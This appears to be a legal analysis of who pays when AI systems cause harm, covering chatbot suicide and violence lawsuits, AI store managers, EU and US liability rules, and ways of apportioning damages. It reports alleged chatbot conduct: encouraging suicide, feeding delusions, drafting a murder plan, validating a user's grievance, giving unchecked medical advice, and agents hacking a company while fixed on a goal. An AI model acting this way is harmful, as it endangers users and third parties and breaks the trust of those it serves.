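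The government refunded the money and settled a class action for A$112 million. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

People who paid the debts had followed a program's directive, and it would be absurd to blame them for failing to check it. Unlike the department, most of them did not know how the calculation worked. The department had also removed much of the human investigation that used to come before a debt notice. An operator that makes people disprove a program's output has in effect decided that the output is correct, and should answer for that decision.

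### AI systems that hire and manage people

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in 2026 with an AI named Luna as its manager. Andon Labs signed the lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs describes such businesses as having no human decision-makers, but also that it formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay.

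If an employee carelessly injured a customer while following the instructions of Luna, the AI store manager, Andon Labs would be vicariously liable. The company would also struggle to disown a job offer made by Luna. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some people work after a single call of five to 15 minutes and did not always disclose that it was an AI. An applicant who accepted such an offer would have good reason to think the company had authorised it.

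Luna has less power to dismiss people than *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, suggests. The post says that Luna approved orders and schedule changes without human sign-off, and that it could "technically" fire someone. In the post, Luna also accepts ownership of the shop's results, which has no legal effect. The first worker dismissed had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

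According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. If so, the humans steered the AI's decision as well as checking it. The dismissal may well have been fair, but Andon Labs could not plausibly describe it as Luna's decision. An investigator who saw only the final recommendation and the human approval would wrongly conclude that the company had followed Luna's lead.

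The company had the power to overrule Luna, and the shop's staff had much less of it. When two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty could not take payment because nobody had authorised staff to do so.

Staff at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm seem to have had more freedom to object. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes the café's AI manager, Mona, as handling nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. According to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. They later put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf for customers to see, which workers who feared for their shifts would be unlikely to do. But the danger of exploding eggs is easy to recognise, so the episode is little evidence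 of whether baristas would catch a mistake about food allergies.

An ordinary employer is more likely to buy its AI from another company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man over 40 alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs, none of which he got. *From Hire to Fire*, an article from the University of Miami's business law review, reports that the court let the claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. In 2024 the judge had accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it part of their hiring. The theory avoids the difficulty with treating software as an agent, because the agent here is the software company, which can break the law and pay damages. The employers who used the tools could still be liable for their own hiring decisions.

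### What makes human review real

Operators often answer criticism by saying that a human approves every decision. Whether that helps them depends on the human's position.

In the warehouse, a supervisor who approves the dispatcher's plan needs to see what is in the drums and what is already in the next bay. The supervisor also needs enough time to check, and six hundred approvals in an eight-hour shift leave 48 seconds for each, with no breaks. The supervisor must know that oxidisers feed fires, or they will not spot the problem however long they look. They must also be able to stop the pallet without asking anyone and without losing pay or promotion. The NEH's acting chairman lacked the information and, in practice, the power to refuse.

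The record of overrides helps test whether the supervisor's review works. If independent checks find errors in 1% of directives and the supervisor approved all 12,000 last month, the supervisor caught none of the about 120 directives with errors. The firm should not be able to present those approvals as a safeguard.

EU law covers these conditions unevenly. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires operators to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system at work. The Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organise work, such as food delivery, through apps.

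| What a reviewer needs | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ability to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Competence and training, with regular evaluation of the system's effects on workers |
| Time | "Necessary support", with no express rule on time | Enough staff for effective oversight |
| Competence | Competence and training | Competence and training |
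| Authority to refuse | Authority, and the ability to override or stop the system | Authority, including the power to override decisions |
| No penalty for refusing | No express protection | Protection from dismissal and discipline |

The directive also gives workers stronger protection against having their accounts suspended or terminated. A human must make any such decision, and workers can ask for a review and get a written reply within two weeks.

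The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, including those used in employment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. For AI built into products under EU safety law, such as machinery, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. But operators must already support AI literacy among the staff who use their systems.

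Even in 2028, the warehouse dispatcher might not count as high-risk under the Act. The Act's list for employment covers systems that recruit people, evaluate their performance, or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A dispatcher that only matches pallets to bays does none of these. If it also scored workers on how often they disobeyed, the Act would probably cover it, but for evaluating workers rather than for where it puts the chemicals, which is the greater danger to the neighbour.

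EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. A worker can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a delivery rider's legal position now depends on whether the rider's country met that deadline and what its law provides. The directive would not cover the warehouse, because its staff don't work through a digital labour platform.

California has taken a simpler step. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make defendants automatically liable, so the logistics firm could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the directive, that the directive did not cause the fire, or that someone else was partly at fault. The first argument would be hard to sustain if logs showed that the dispatcher had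 sent an oxidiser to the same bay in March.

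## Assessing the company that built the AI

If the logistics firm took reasonable care, or has no money, the neighbour will seek compensation from the AI company that built the dispatcher. That company sold a program that displayed "Store in bay 14" on a screen, but it never handled the oxidiser. Courts have been wary for decades of making companies pay for what people do after reading the companies' words.

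### Four claims against a developer

A claimant can frame the case in several ways, and most complaints against developers combine them.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | How it might apply to the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Nobody tested the dispatcher on combinations of chemicals |
| Design defect | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous | The software has no rule keeping oxidisers away from fuel |
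| Failure to warn | The developer did not disclose a danger it knew or should have known about | It knew the dispatcher ignored hazard classes and did not tell the logistics firm |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The developer carelessly gave false information, and someone reasonably relied on it | The screen described bay 14 as "safety-approved" |

A careful company can still be liable for a defective design in many American states. Courts there usually ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a feasible alternative would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself, rely on the consumer-expectations test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

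Under the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for misrepresentation when it leads to physical harm to third parties, even if they never saw the information. The neighbour would therefore not need to have read the dispatcher's screen. But the worker's reliance on the information must have been reasonable, and this worker suspected that the directive was wrong.

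The neighbour's case against the company depends largely on whether the law treats the program as a product. If it does, the neighbour can use product liability law, which some lawyers call "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). If the program is instead a service or a form of expression, the neighbour will probably have to prove that the company was careless, even though its engineering records are secret.

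### Aeronautical charts and a mushroom guide

In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people aboard. The pilots had a chart from the publisher Jeppesen that showed the approach from above and from the side. The two views appeared to have the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the chart was a defective product, although its words and numbers were correct. Pilots use such a chart to understand an approach at a glance, and the difference in scale made this one misleading when read that way.

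In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict against Jeppesen over a cargo plane that hit a mountain in Alaska. Jeppesen argued that it had only republished the faulty approach procedure, which the federal government had designed. The court held Jeppesen liable because Jeppesen had turned the government's text into its own product. A court might likewise hold an AI company liable for an error that the company blamed on its training data.

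*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) reached the opposite result. Two people who used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book, because the threat of strict liability could deter authors from sharing what they know. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which it called "highly technical tools", as more like a compass than a book about using one. The negligence claim also failed because the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts.

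The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper's health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

The distinction is hard to see from the victims' side, because the pilots and the mushroom hunters both trusted a published description when a mistake could kill them. The best justification is that a chart has one narrow job and its maker can test whether it does it. The warehouse dispatcher is similar, since it exists to assign bays. Nobody reads its output for ideas, and workers act on it within seconds.

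Chatbots are harder to classify. A chatbot can answer a question about the particular mushroom in a user's photograph, which an encyclopedia can't do, and the developer can't blame an outside author for the answer. But the same chatbot also discusses religion and poetry, and strict liability for every false sentence would give the developer reason to make it refuse useful questions. Courts could classify each output by its purpose instead of choosing one label for the whole program. They would then treat a drug dose or a storage bay like a reading from an instrument, and an essay on medical ethics like a book.

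### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American ruling concerns Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. According to Futurism, a technology news site, she alleges that the company recklessly released chatbots that emotionally and sexually abused her son.

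On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful death claim. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also rejected the argument that software can never be a product, a decision that Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes as an extension of earlier rulings on social media. But she treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

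That line is hard to apply to an instruction because the harm comes through the words. One practical test is whether the developer could have fixed the fault without taking a side on any idea. An age check or a rule against storing oxidisers beside fuel would pass, but a ban on gloomy fiction would not.

The companies also relied on the First Amendment. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that Conway accepted that they could assert their users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, an American free-speech group, challenged that refusal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that developers make expressive choices when they train a model and that users add their own expression through what they type.

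FIRE has a good point about fiction and conversation, but its argument is much less convincing for a program that assigns pallets to bays. The argument also creates a problem for developers, since a company that describes the output as its own expression will struggle to deny that a false answer was its own statement. And free speech has never ruled out all liability for words, as people can still sue over fraud and defamation.

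The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling. The decision matters mainly because it let a product liability claim over a chatbot go forward. The mushroom hunters lost at a later stage, when the court could consider the evidence, while Garcia's case settled before any judge had evaluated her evidence. Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, attributes this to allegations that Google had given Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. A company that supplies part of a system may therefore have to defend itself alongside the company that sells it.

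### Directions to violence and self-harm

Joel Gavalas sued Google on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. He alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was conscious and was his wife, and that he had to free it. In late September 2025 Jonathan allegedly went armed with knives to an area near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that never came. According to the complaint, Gemini then encouraged him to kill himself so that he could join it, and he died a few days later. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* also lists the allegation that Jonathan's account had triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags without anyone intervening.

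Google has not accepted this account. Its *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and that Google's models generally perform well in such conversations but "are not perfect". By July Google was asking the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarises its argument that nobody can bring a tort claim over a "hazard" in words and ideas, which is essentially the reasoning of *Winter*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

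Google could also argue that Jonathan's own decision broke the causal chain. American courts have traditionally held that suicide, as a deliberate act, breaks that chain. They make an exception when the defendant's wrong produced a delusion or an impulse the person could not resist, and Joel Gavalas's allegations appear to fit this exception. Gemini also allegedly supplied Jonathan's motive, which makes it harder to call his decision independent.

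The harder question may be whether Jonathan would have died without Gemini. He was going through a divorce, his father's lawyer told the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). OpenAI makes this kind of argument in the Raine case, saying that Adam Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

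The hundred referrals can support either side. They suggest that the safeguards worked as OpenAI intended, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. A jury would need to read the messages between the referrals.

A user's age also matters. On 4 November 2026, lawyers sued Google on behalf of a girl they call Emma, who was 13 when Gemini allegedly diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders and helped her plan her suicide. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, says she met the chatbot through Google search on a school laptop. If these allegations are true, Google would have more trouble arguing that the choice was hers than if she had been an adult.

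Developers have a stronger argument that they did not cause the harm when the user harms somebody else, because a deliberate killing is the standard example of an act that breaks the chain of causation. A killing does not break the chain if it was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which her husband died. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

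A gunman who had already decided to kill and used ChatGPT for practical details acted on his own motive. In a North Carolina case described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, ChatGPT allegedly fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If ChatGPT created her motive, her decision was less independent of the chatbot. The practical details might still matter in the gunman's case if a reasonable developer would have blocked them.

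Developers also know more about their users than the mushroom book's publisher could. O'Brien reports that in June 2025 OpenAI banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and killed eight people in British Columbia the following February. A general risk that some user will be violent probably creates no duty to warn, but the situation is different when a developer has flagged a conversation about a named school. A court might compare the developer's responsibility to the duty that some American states place on therapists whose patients threaten identifiable people.

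Few of these questions have reached a judge. In April 2026 a federal judge let a lawsuit against OpenAI proceed. It concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The judge ruled only on whether a similar case in state court should end or delay the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. A San Francisco court is handling twelve other cases against OpenAI together, according to the National Law Review.

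### Medical advice

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports his claim that the advice broke California law. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* summarises another case, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

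A patient who takes the dose that a chatbot recommends does not break the chain of causation, because the advice was meant to be followed. The dispute is more likely to be about whether the advice influenced what the patient did. OpenAI could argue that Rosenthal would have done the same without ChatGPT if he had already stopped listening to his doctor and asked it only for approval. This argument fails if he was following his doctor's instructions until ChatGPT suggested something else. The dates of the messages should help show which happened.

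The pastor has to prove what would have happened if he had gone to hospital sooner. Even if a doctor would have found a clot on Monday, before the pastor collapsed on Friday, he would have to show that treatment on Monday would probably have prevented the embolism. If treatment had only a 30% chance of preventing it, he would lose in many states, although some compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery.

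An unlicensed practice claim doesn't avoid this problem. A licensing law may show that ChatGPT should not have given the advice, but a licensed doctor might have recommended the same dose. So Rosenthal would still need evidence that the dose was wrong for him and that OpenAI could reasonably have prevented the error. OpenAI might point to all the people who got good advice they could not otherwise afford. Those benefits matter in judging whether the overall design is reasonable, but they don't excuse leaving a known and easily corrected mistake in place.

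### Legal advice that harmed a third party

Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI over alleged harm from a chatbot that the insurer had not used itself. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out its allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she asked her attorney about reopening it, and he told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and ChatGPT agreed that she had. She dismissed her attorneys, tried to reopen the case and eventually filed more than 60 documents in two lawsuits. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT wrote all of them and that one contained an invented citation.

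Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding Dela Torre's abuse of the legal process, and practising law without a licence. The case was undecided in October 2026.

Her decision to sue does not automatically defeat the claim about the settlement, because the wrong is inducing someone else to break a contract, which includes that person's choice to break it. Nippon's difficulty is proving that OpenAI intended the breach. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI itself, which formed its intent in how it trained the model and knew about the chats through its monitoring program.

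OpenAI has the stronger argument. Training a chatbot to be agreeable or to draft legal documents does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to breach this settlement. Software that scans chats for abuse also gives the company much less knowledge than it would have if an employee had read the release. Nippon has cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The report described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. An engineer can usefully describe software that way without conceding that the software or the company has the intent this tort requires.

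Dela Torre already wanted to reopen the case when she consulted ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may have affected the scale of the litigation more than her decision to begin it. A person without legal training would have trouble producing 60 filings alone, and a lawyer would probably have refused to produce them.

The licensing claim has a different weakness. Kalish points out that a 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon sued under an older law aimed at unlicensed individuals. A court could reject the claim for that reason without deciding much about chatbots. OpenAI says ChatGPT "advances access to justice", and many people who represent themselves have no lawyer to ask. A ban on all legal help from AI would hurt them, whereas negligence law could target specific failures such as invented citations. But courts seldom allow a negligence claim by a stranger who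 has lost only money, so Nippon might recover nothing even if ChatGPT's advice was plainly careless.

### The defence that users were told to check

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. It has a different effect on each kind of claim:

- In a claim for misrepresentation, the notice can make the user's reliance less reasonable.
- In a claim for failure to warn, it helps only if it describes the danger that caused the harm.
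- In a claim for design defect, it does not excuse a developer that could easily have removed the danger.
- Against somebody who never saw it, such as the warehouse's neighbour or Nippon Life, it cannot work as a contractual waiver.

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in a 2025 case in Georgia. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. This was false, and Walters sued for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon worked out that the story was untrue. He was also the only reader and published nothing, so the facts were about as favourable to a developer as they could be.

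Google lost a similar argument in a Munich court in June 2026. The ruling, which Schneier and Sanders welcome, concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. The court refused to leave the checking to users, which seems right as a general principle. People read a summary so that they don't have to open the sources, and a company that offers summaries should expect this. A person falsely described in a summary is in an even worse position, because they can't make other readers check it.

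American courts may still be divided on the point. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The refusal lets the case proceed but does not decide who should win. The Munich ruling does not bind American judges, and liability for a false statement on a search page does not settle who pays when someone follows bad advice and gets hurt.

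Companies also use contracts to shift the risk. Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) that developers use liability limits and similar terms to make customers supervise systems they cannot understand, which turns the customer into a "liability shield". A fair test of such a term is whether the customer could do what it requires. A worker can follow "Check the hazard label before storing chemicals" in seconds, but would have to repeat the dispatcher's job to follow "Verify all outputs".

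### Whether a prosecutor could charge a developer

No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer over what a user did on a chatbot's advice. Florida has come closest. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, began an inquiry into OpenAI and widened it to consider criminal charges. On 1 June 2026 he brought a civil suit (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In late September he asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would restrict the company without convicting it of anything. The injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

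*Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that Uthmeier has also called for new criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity. His request suggests that he sees gaps in the existing law. To convict a company of helping with a murder, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that someone there knew about the crime and meant to assist, which a chatbot's reply to a gunman does not show.

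Offences of recklessness or criminal negligence are a more plausible route. In 2020 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire, although nobody at the company intended the deaths. A prosecutor could try the same approach against a developer whose staff had documented that a model encouraged suicidal users and released it anyway. The prosecutor would still have to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, which would be harder than in the wildfire case because a person's decision comes between the company's conduct and the death.

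### European and American proposals

The EU has expanded developers' liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A person harmed by a defective program will not have to prove that the developer was careless. If the developer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely. Developers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

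In the United States, the RISE Act would move in the opposite direction. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and Congress has not passed it. It would protect a developer from civil claims over its AI's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, documentation on how the system works and where it fails. Developers who acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the protection.

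| | EU Product Liability Directive | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Liability for defective software without proof of fault | A shield against claims when professionals use the AI |
| Claimants left without a claim under it or because of it | Companies and public bodies | Clients and patients who want to sue the developer |
| Harms left out | Purely financial loss, discrimination, breaches of privacy, damage to property used only for business | No kind of harm in particular, because the shield depends on who used the AI |
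| Claims it does not affect | Those under national negligence and contract law | Those by people who used the AI directly |

The European rules would help a homeowner next to the warehouse but not a company that owned the building next door. They would cover death and medically recognised psychological injury of the kind alleged in *Gavalas*, but not the losses of a claimant like Nippon Life, which is a company and has lost only money. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so claimants the directive does not cover depend on each country's ordinary rules.

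The directive also leaves the problem of the mushroom guide partly unsolved. Its preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's false answer is only information, as the horseradish column was. The claimant would reply that the answer is evidence that the software that produced it is defective. That reply is convincing for a dispatcher, whose only function is to produce safe and efficient placements. It is less certain for a general chatbot, and the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

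The RISE Act would not protect the AI company in the warehouse case, because a warehouse worker is not a learned professional. It also would not affect claims like Rosenthal's, since he asked ChatGPT himself. But if a doctor had asked the same question and passed on the answer, the Act would let the patient sue only the doctor, who would need enough insurance to cover the developer's error.

Supporters of the bill can borrow the reasoning behind the learned-intermediary rule. The requirement to publish known failures is also valuable, since patients' lawyers would otherwise have to fight for that information. But the bill goes further than the learned-intermediary rule by also protecting the developer from claims about the design. It also assumes that the professional can catch the mistake. A doctor can see that five times the standard dose needs checking, but if an AI misses a tumour that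 no competent radiologist could have seen on the scan, the radiologist who relied on it may have done nothing wrong, and the patient would have nobody to claim from.

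## Dividing the loss among user, operator and developer

Suppose the neighbour sues the worker, the logistics firm and the AI company over the fire and wins against all three. The court assigns 10% of the fault to the worker, who obeyed despite having doubts; 55% to the firm, which did nothing after the near miss in March; and 35% to the AI company, which sold a dispatcher with no rule about dangerous combinations. The court must then turn these shares into payments.

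Dividing damages according to each party's share of the fault is called comparative fault. The percentages are judgements, and another court might have given the AI company 20% or 50%. American courts typically look at how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew, and how closely the conduct was connected to the harm. The victim's own carelessness can also reduce the award. If the neighbour had stacked timber against the shared wall, the court might assign the neighbour 10% of the fault and award only $900,000.

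### Several liability and joint liability

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of them. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) explains that a defendant who pays more than its share may have a right of contribution, a claim against the others for the excess. Some laws divide contribution equally and others by fault.

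The table shows what each party finally pays when contribution is based on fault. In the last row, the neighbour collects everything from the firm, which can recover no more than $60,000 from the AI company under their contract.

| Situation | Worker | Firm | AI company | Neighbour's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, everyone can pay | $100,000 | $550,000 | $350,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, everyone can pay | $100,000 | $550,000 | $350,000 | $0 |
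| Several, the AI company is bankrupt | $100,000 | $550,000 | $0 | $350,000 |
| Joint and several, the AI company is bankrupt | $154,000 | $846,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several, with the contractual cap | $100,000 | $840,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

Few warehouse workers have $100,000, and the firm is vicariously liable for the worker's carelessness, so it will usually pay the worker's share as well as its own. The firm's total is then $650,000 in the first three rows, $1,000,000 in the fourth and $940,000 in the fifth.

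Testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2011) made the standard objection to joint liability, that a defendant who was 1% at fault may have to pay 100% of the damages. This seems harsh, but if that defendant cannot be made to pay, the loss falls on a neighbour who was not at fault.

Joint liability also changes what the companies can expect to pay when the outcome of the trial is uncertain. Suppose the neighbour has an even chance of beating each company, and the two results are independent. The neighbour can expect to recover $500,000 on average under several liability, but $750,000 under joint liability, because beating either company is then enough to recover everything. By the method Kornhauser and Revesz use, the expected payment of the AI company, which has the smaller share of fault, nearly doubles from $175,000 to $337,500, while the firm's rises by about a quarter, from $325,000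 to $412,500.

In their view, whether that is fair depends on why the neighbour has only an even chance. If the AI company really was careless but its software is too opaque for the neighbour to prove the carelessness reliably, joint liability brings the company's expected payment closer to the harm it caused. If there is real doubt about whether the company was careless, joint liability makes it pay too much.

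The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets out five systems used by American states. Two are the pure rules, and the other three are compromises. One reallocates a bankrupt defendant's share, one applies joint liability only to defendants above a threshold of fault, and one varies the rule by type of damages. California, for example, keeps joint liability for economic losses such as the neighbour's building, but not for pain and suffering.

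Liability thresholds can make small differences in fault expensive. Pennsylvania now generally holds a defendant jointly liable only if it bears at least 60% of the fault. The firm's own 55% would fall short, but if the court added the worker's 10%, the firm could owe the full $1,000,000.

Colorado has considered both approaches for AI. An earlier bill would have made developers and operators jointly and severally liable when an operator's use of an AI system broke any law. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, instead divides liability between them according to their relative fault and creates no new joint liability. It applies to discrimination claims over decisions such as hiring, so it would not cover the fire.

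### When somebody can't pay

If the AI company is bankrupt, someone else must bear $350,000 of the loss. The neighbour bears it under several liability, and the firm bears it under joint liability. The firm deserves more sympathy if the AI company deceived it, but it chose its supplier and could have asked for accounts or proof of insurance, which the neighbour had no opportunity to do.

The answer is less obvious if the neighbour was partly at fault. Zavos, writing about California law, argues that the remaining parties, including the claimant, should share the bankrupt party's part in proportion to their fault. Suppose the neighbour is 10% at fault because of the timber, and the firm's own share drops to 45%. The neighbour would recover $900,000 under joint liability, $550,000 under several liability and about $846,000 under Zavos's rule. Zavos's rule seems the fairest because it treats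 a careless claimant like a careless defendant.

Joint liability can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose the logistics firm has assets of $700,000. Under several liability, it could pay its $650,000 share and would lose more if its carelessness made the fire worse. If it expects to owe the AI company's share too, the total exceeds its assets, and further damage costs it nothing. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect and conclude that neither rule always deters carelessness better when defendants have limited money.

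Joint liability does not fully protect the neighbour either. If the neighbour wins against the bankrupt AI company but loses against the firm, no solvent defendant is left to pay. A low settlement can also reduce what the neighbour recovers. If the AI company settles for $200,000, some courts subtract that sum from the claim against the firm, leaving $800,000. Others subtract the AI company's whole 35% share, leaving $650,000, so the neighbour ends up $150,000 short.

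Under the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, the operator could be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The operator could then seek an indemnity (reimbursement) from the developer. That right could be useful against a foreign company with money but is worth little against a bankrupt one.

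When the developer is in court and can pay, the bill would generally remove an operator from the case if it had neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it. The logistics firm was merely careless, so it could leave the federal case despite bearing most of the fault. The neighbour would have to use state negligence law to recover damages from it.

### What the contract changes

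A contract between the firm and the AI company can change how the two companies divide the cost, but it can't take away the neighbour's claim.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a typical cap, which limits each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap covers negligence and strict liability as well as breach of contract, as far as the law allows. The terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. If the dispatcher's contract had the same terms and the firm paid $60,000 a year, the firm might recover only $60,000 of the $350,000 it sought from the AI company.

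Because of the cap, the final split depends on whom the neighbour pursues. If the neighbour collects $650,000 from the firm and $350,000 from the AI company, neither needs contribution from the other and the cap has no effect. If the neighbour collects everything from the firm, the firm recovers only $60,000 of the AI company's $350,000 share and loses another $290,000. Because Anthropic's limit protects both parties, an AI company that paid the neighbour the whole $1,000,000 might likewise recover only $60,000 from the firm. The companies would first argue about whether the cap covers contribution claims at all.

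An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, and Anthropic's terms exempt indemnities from the cap. But Anthropic promises to cover customers only against claims that their authorised use of its services, or the resulting outputs, infringe intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) describe a similar promise to business customers who build on its models, and neither promise would cover liability for a fire.

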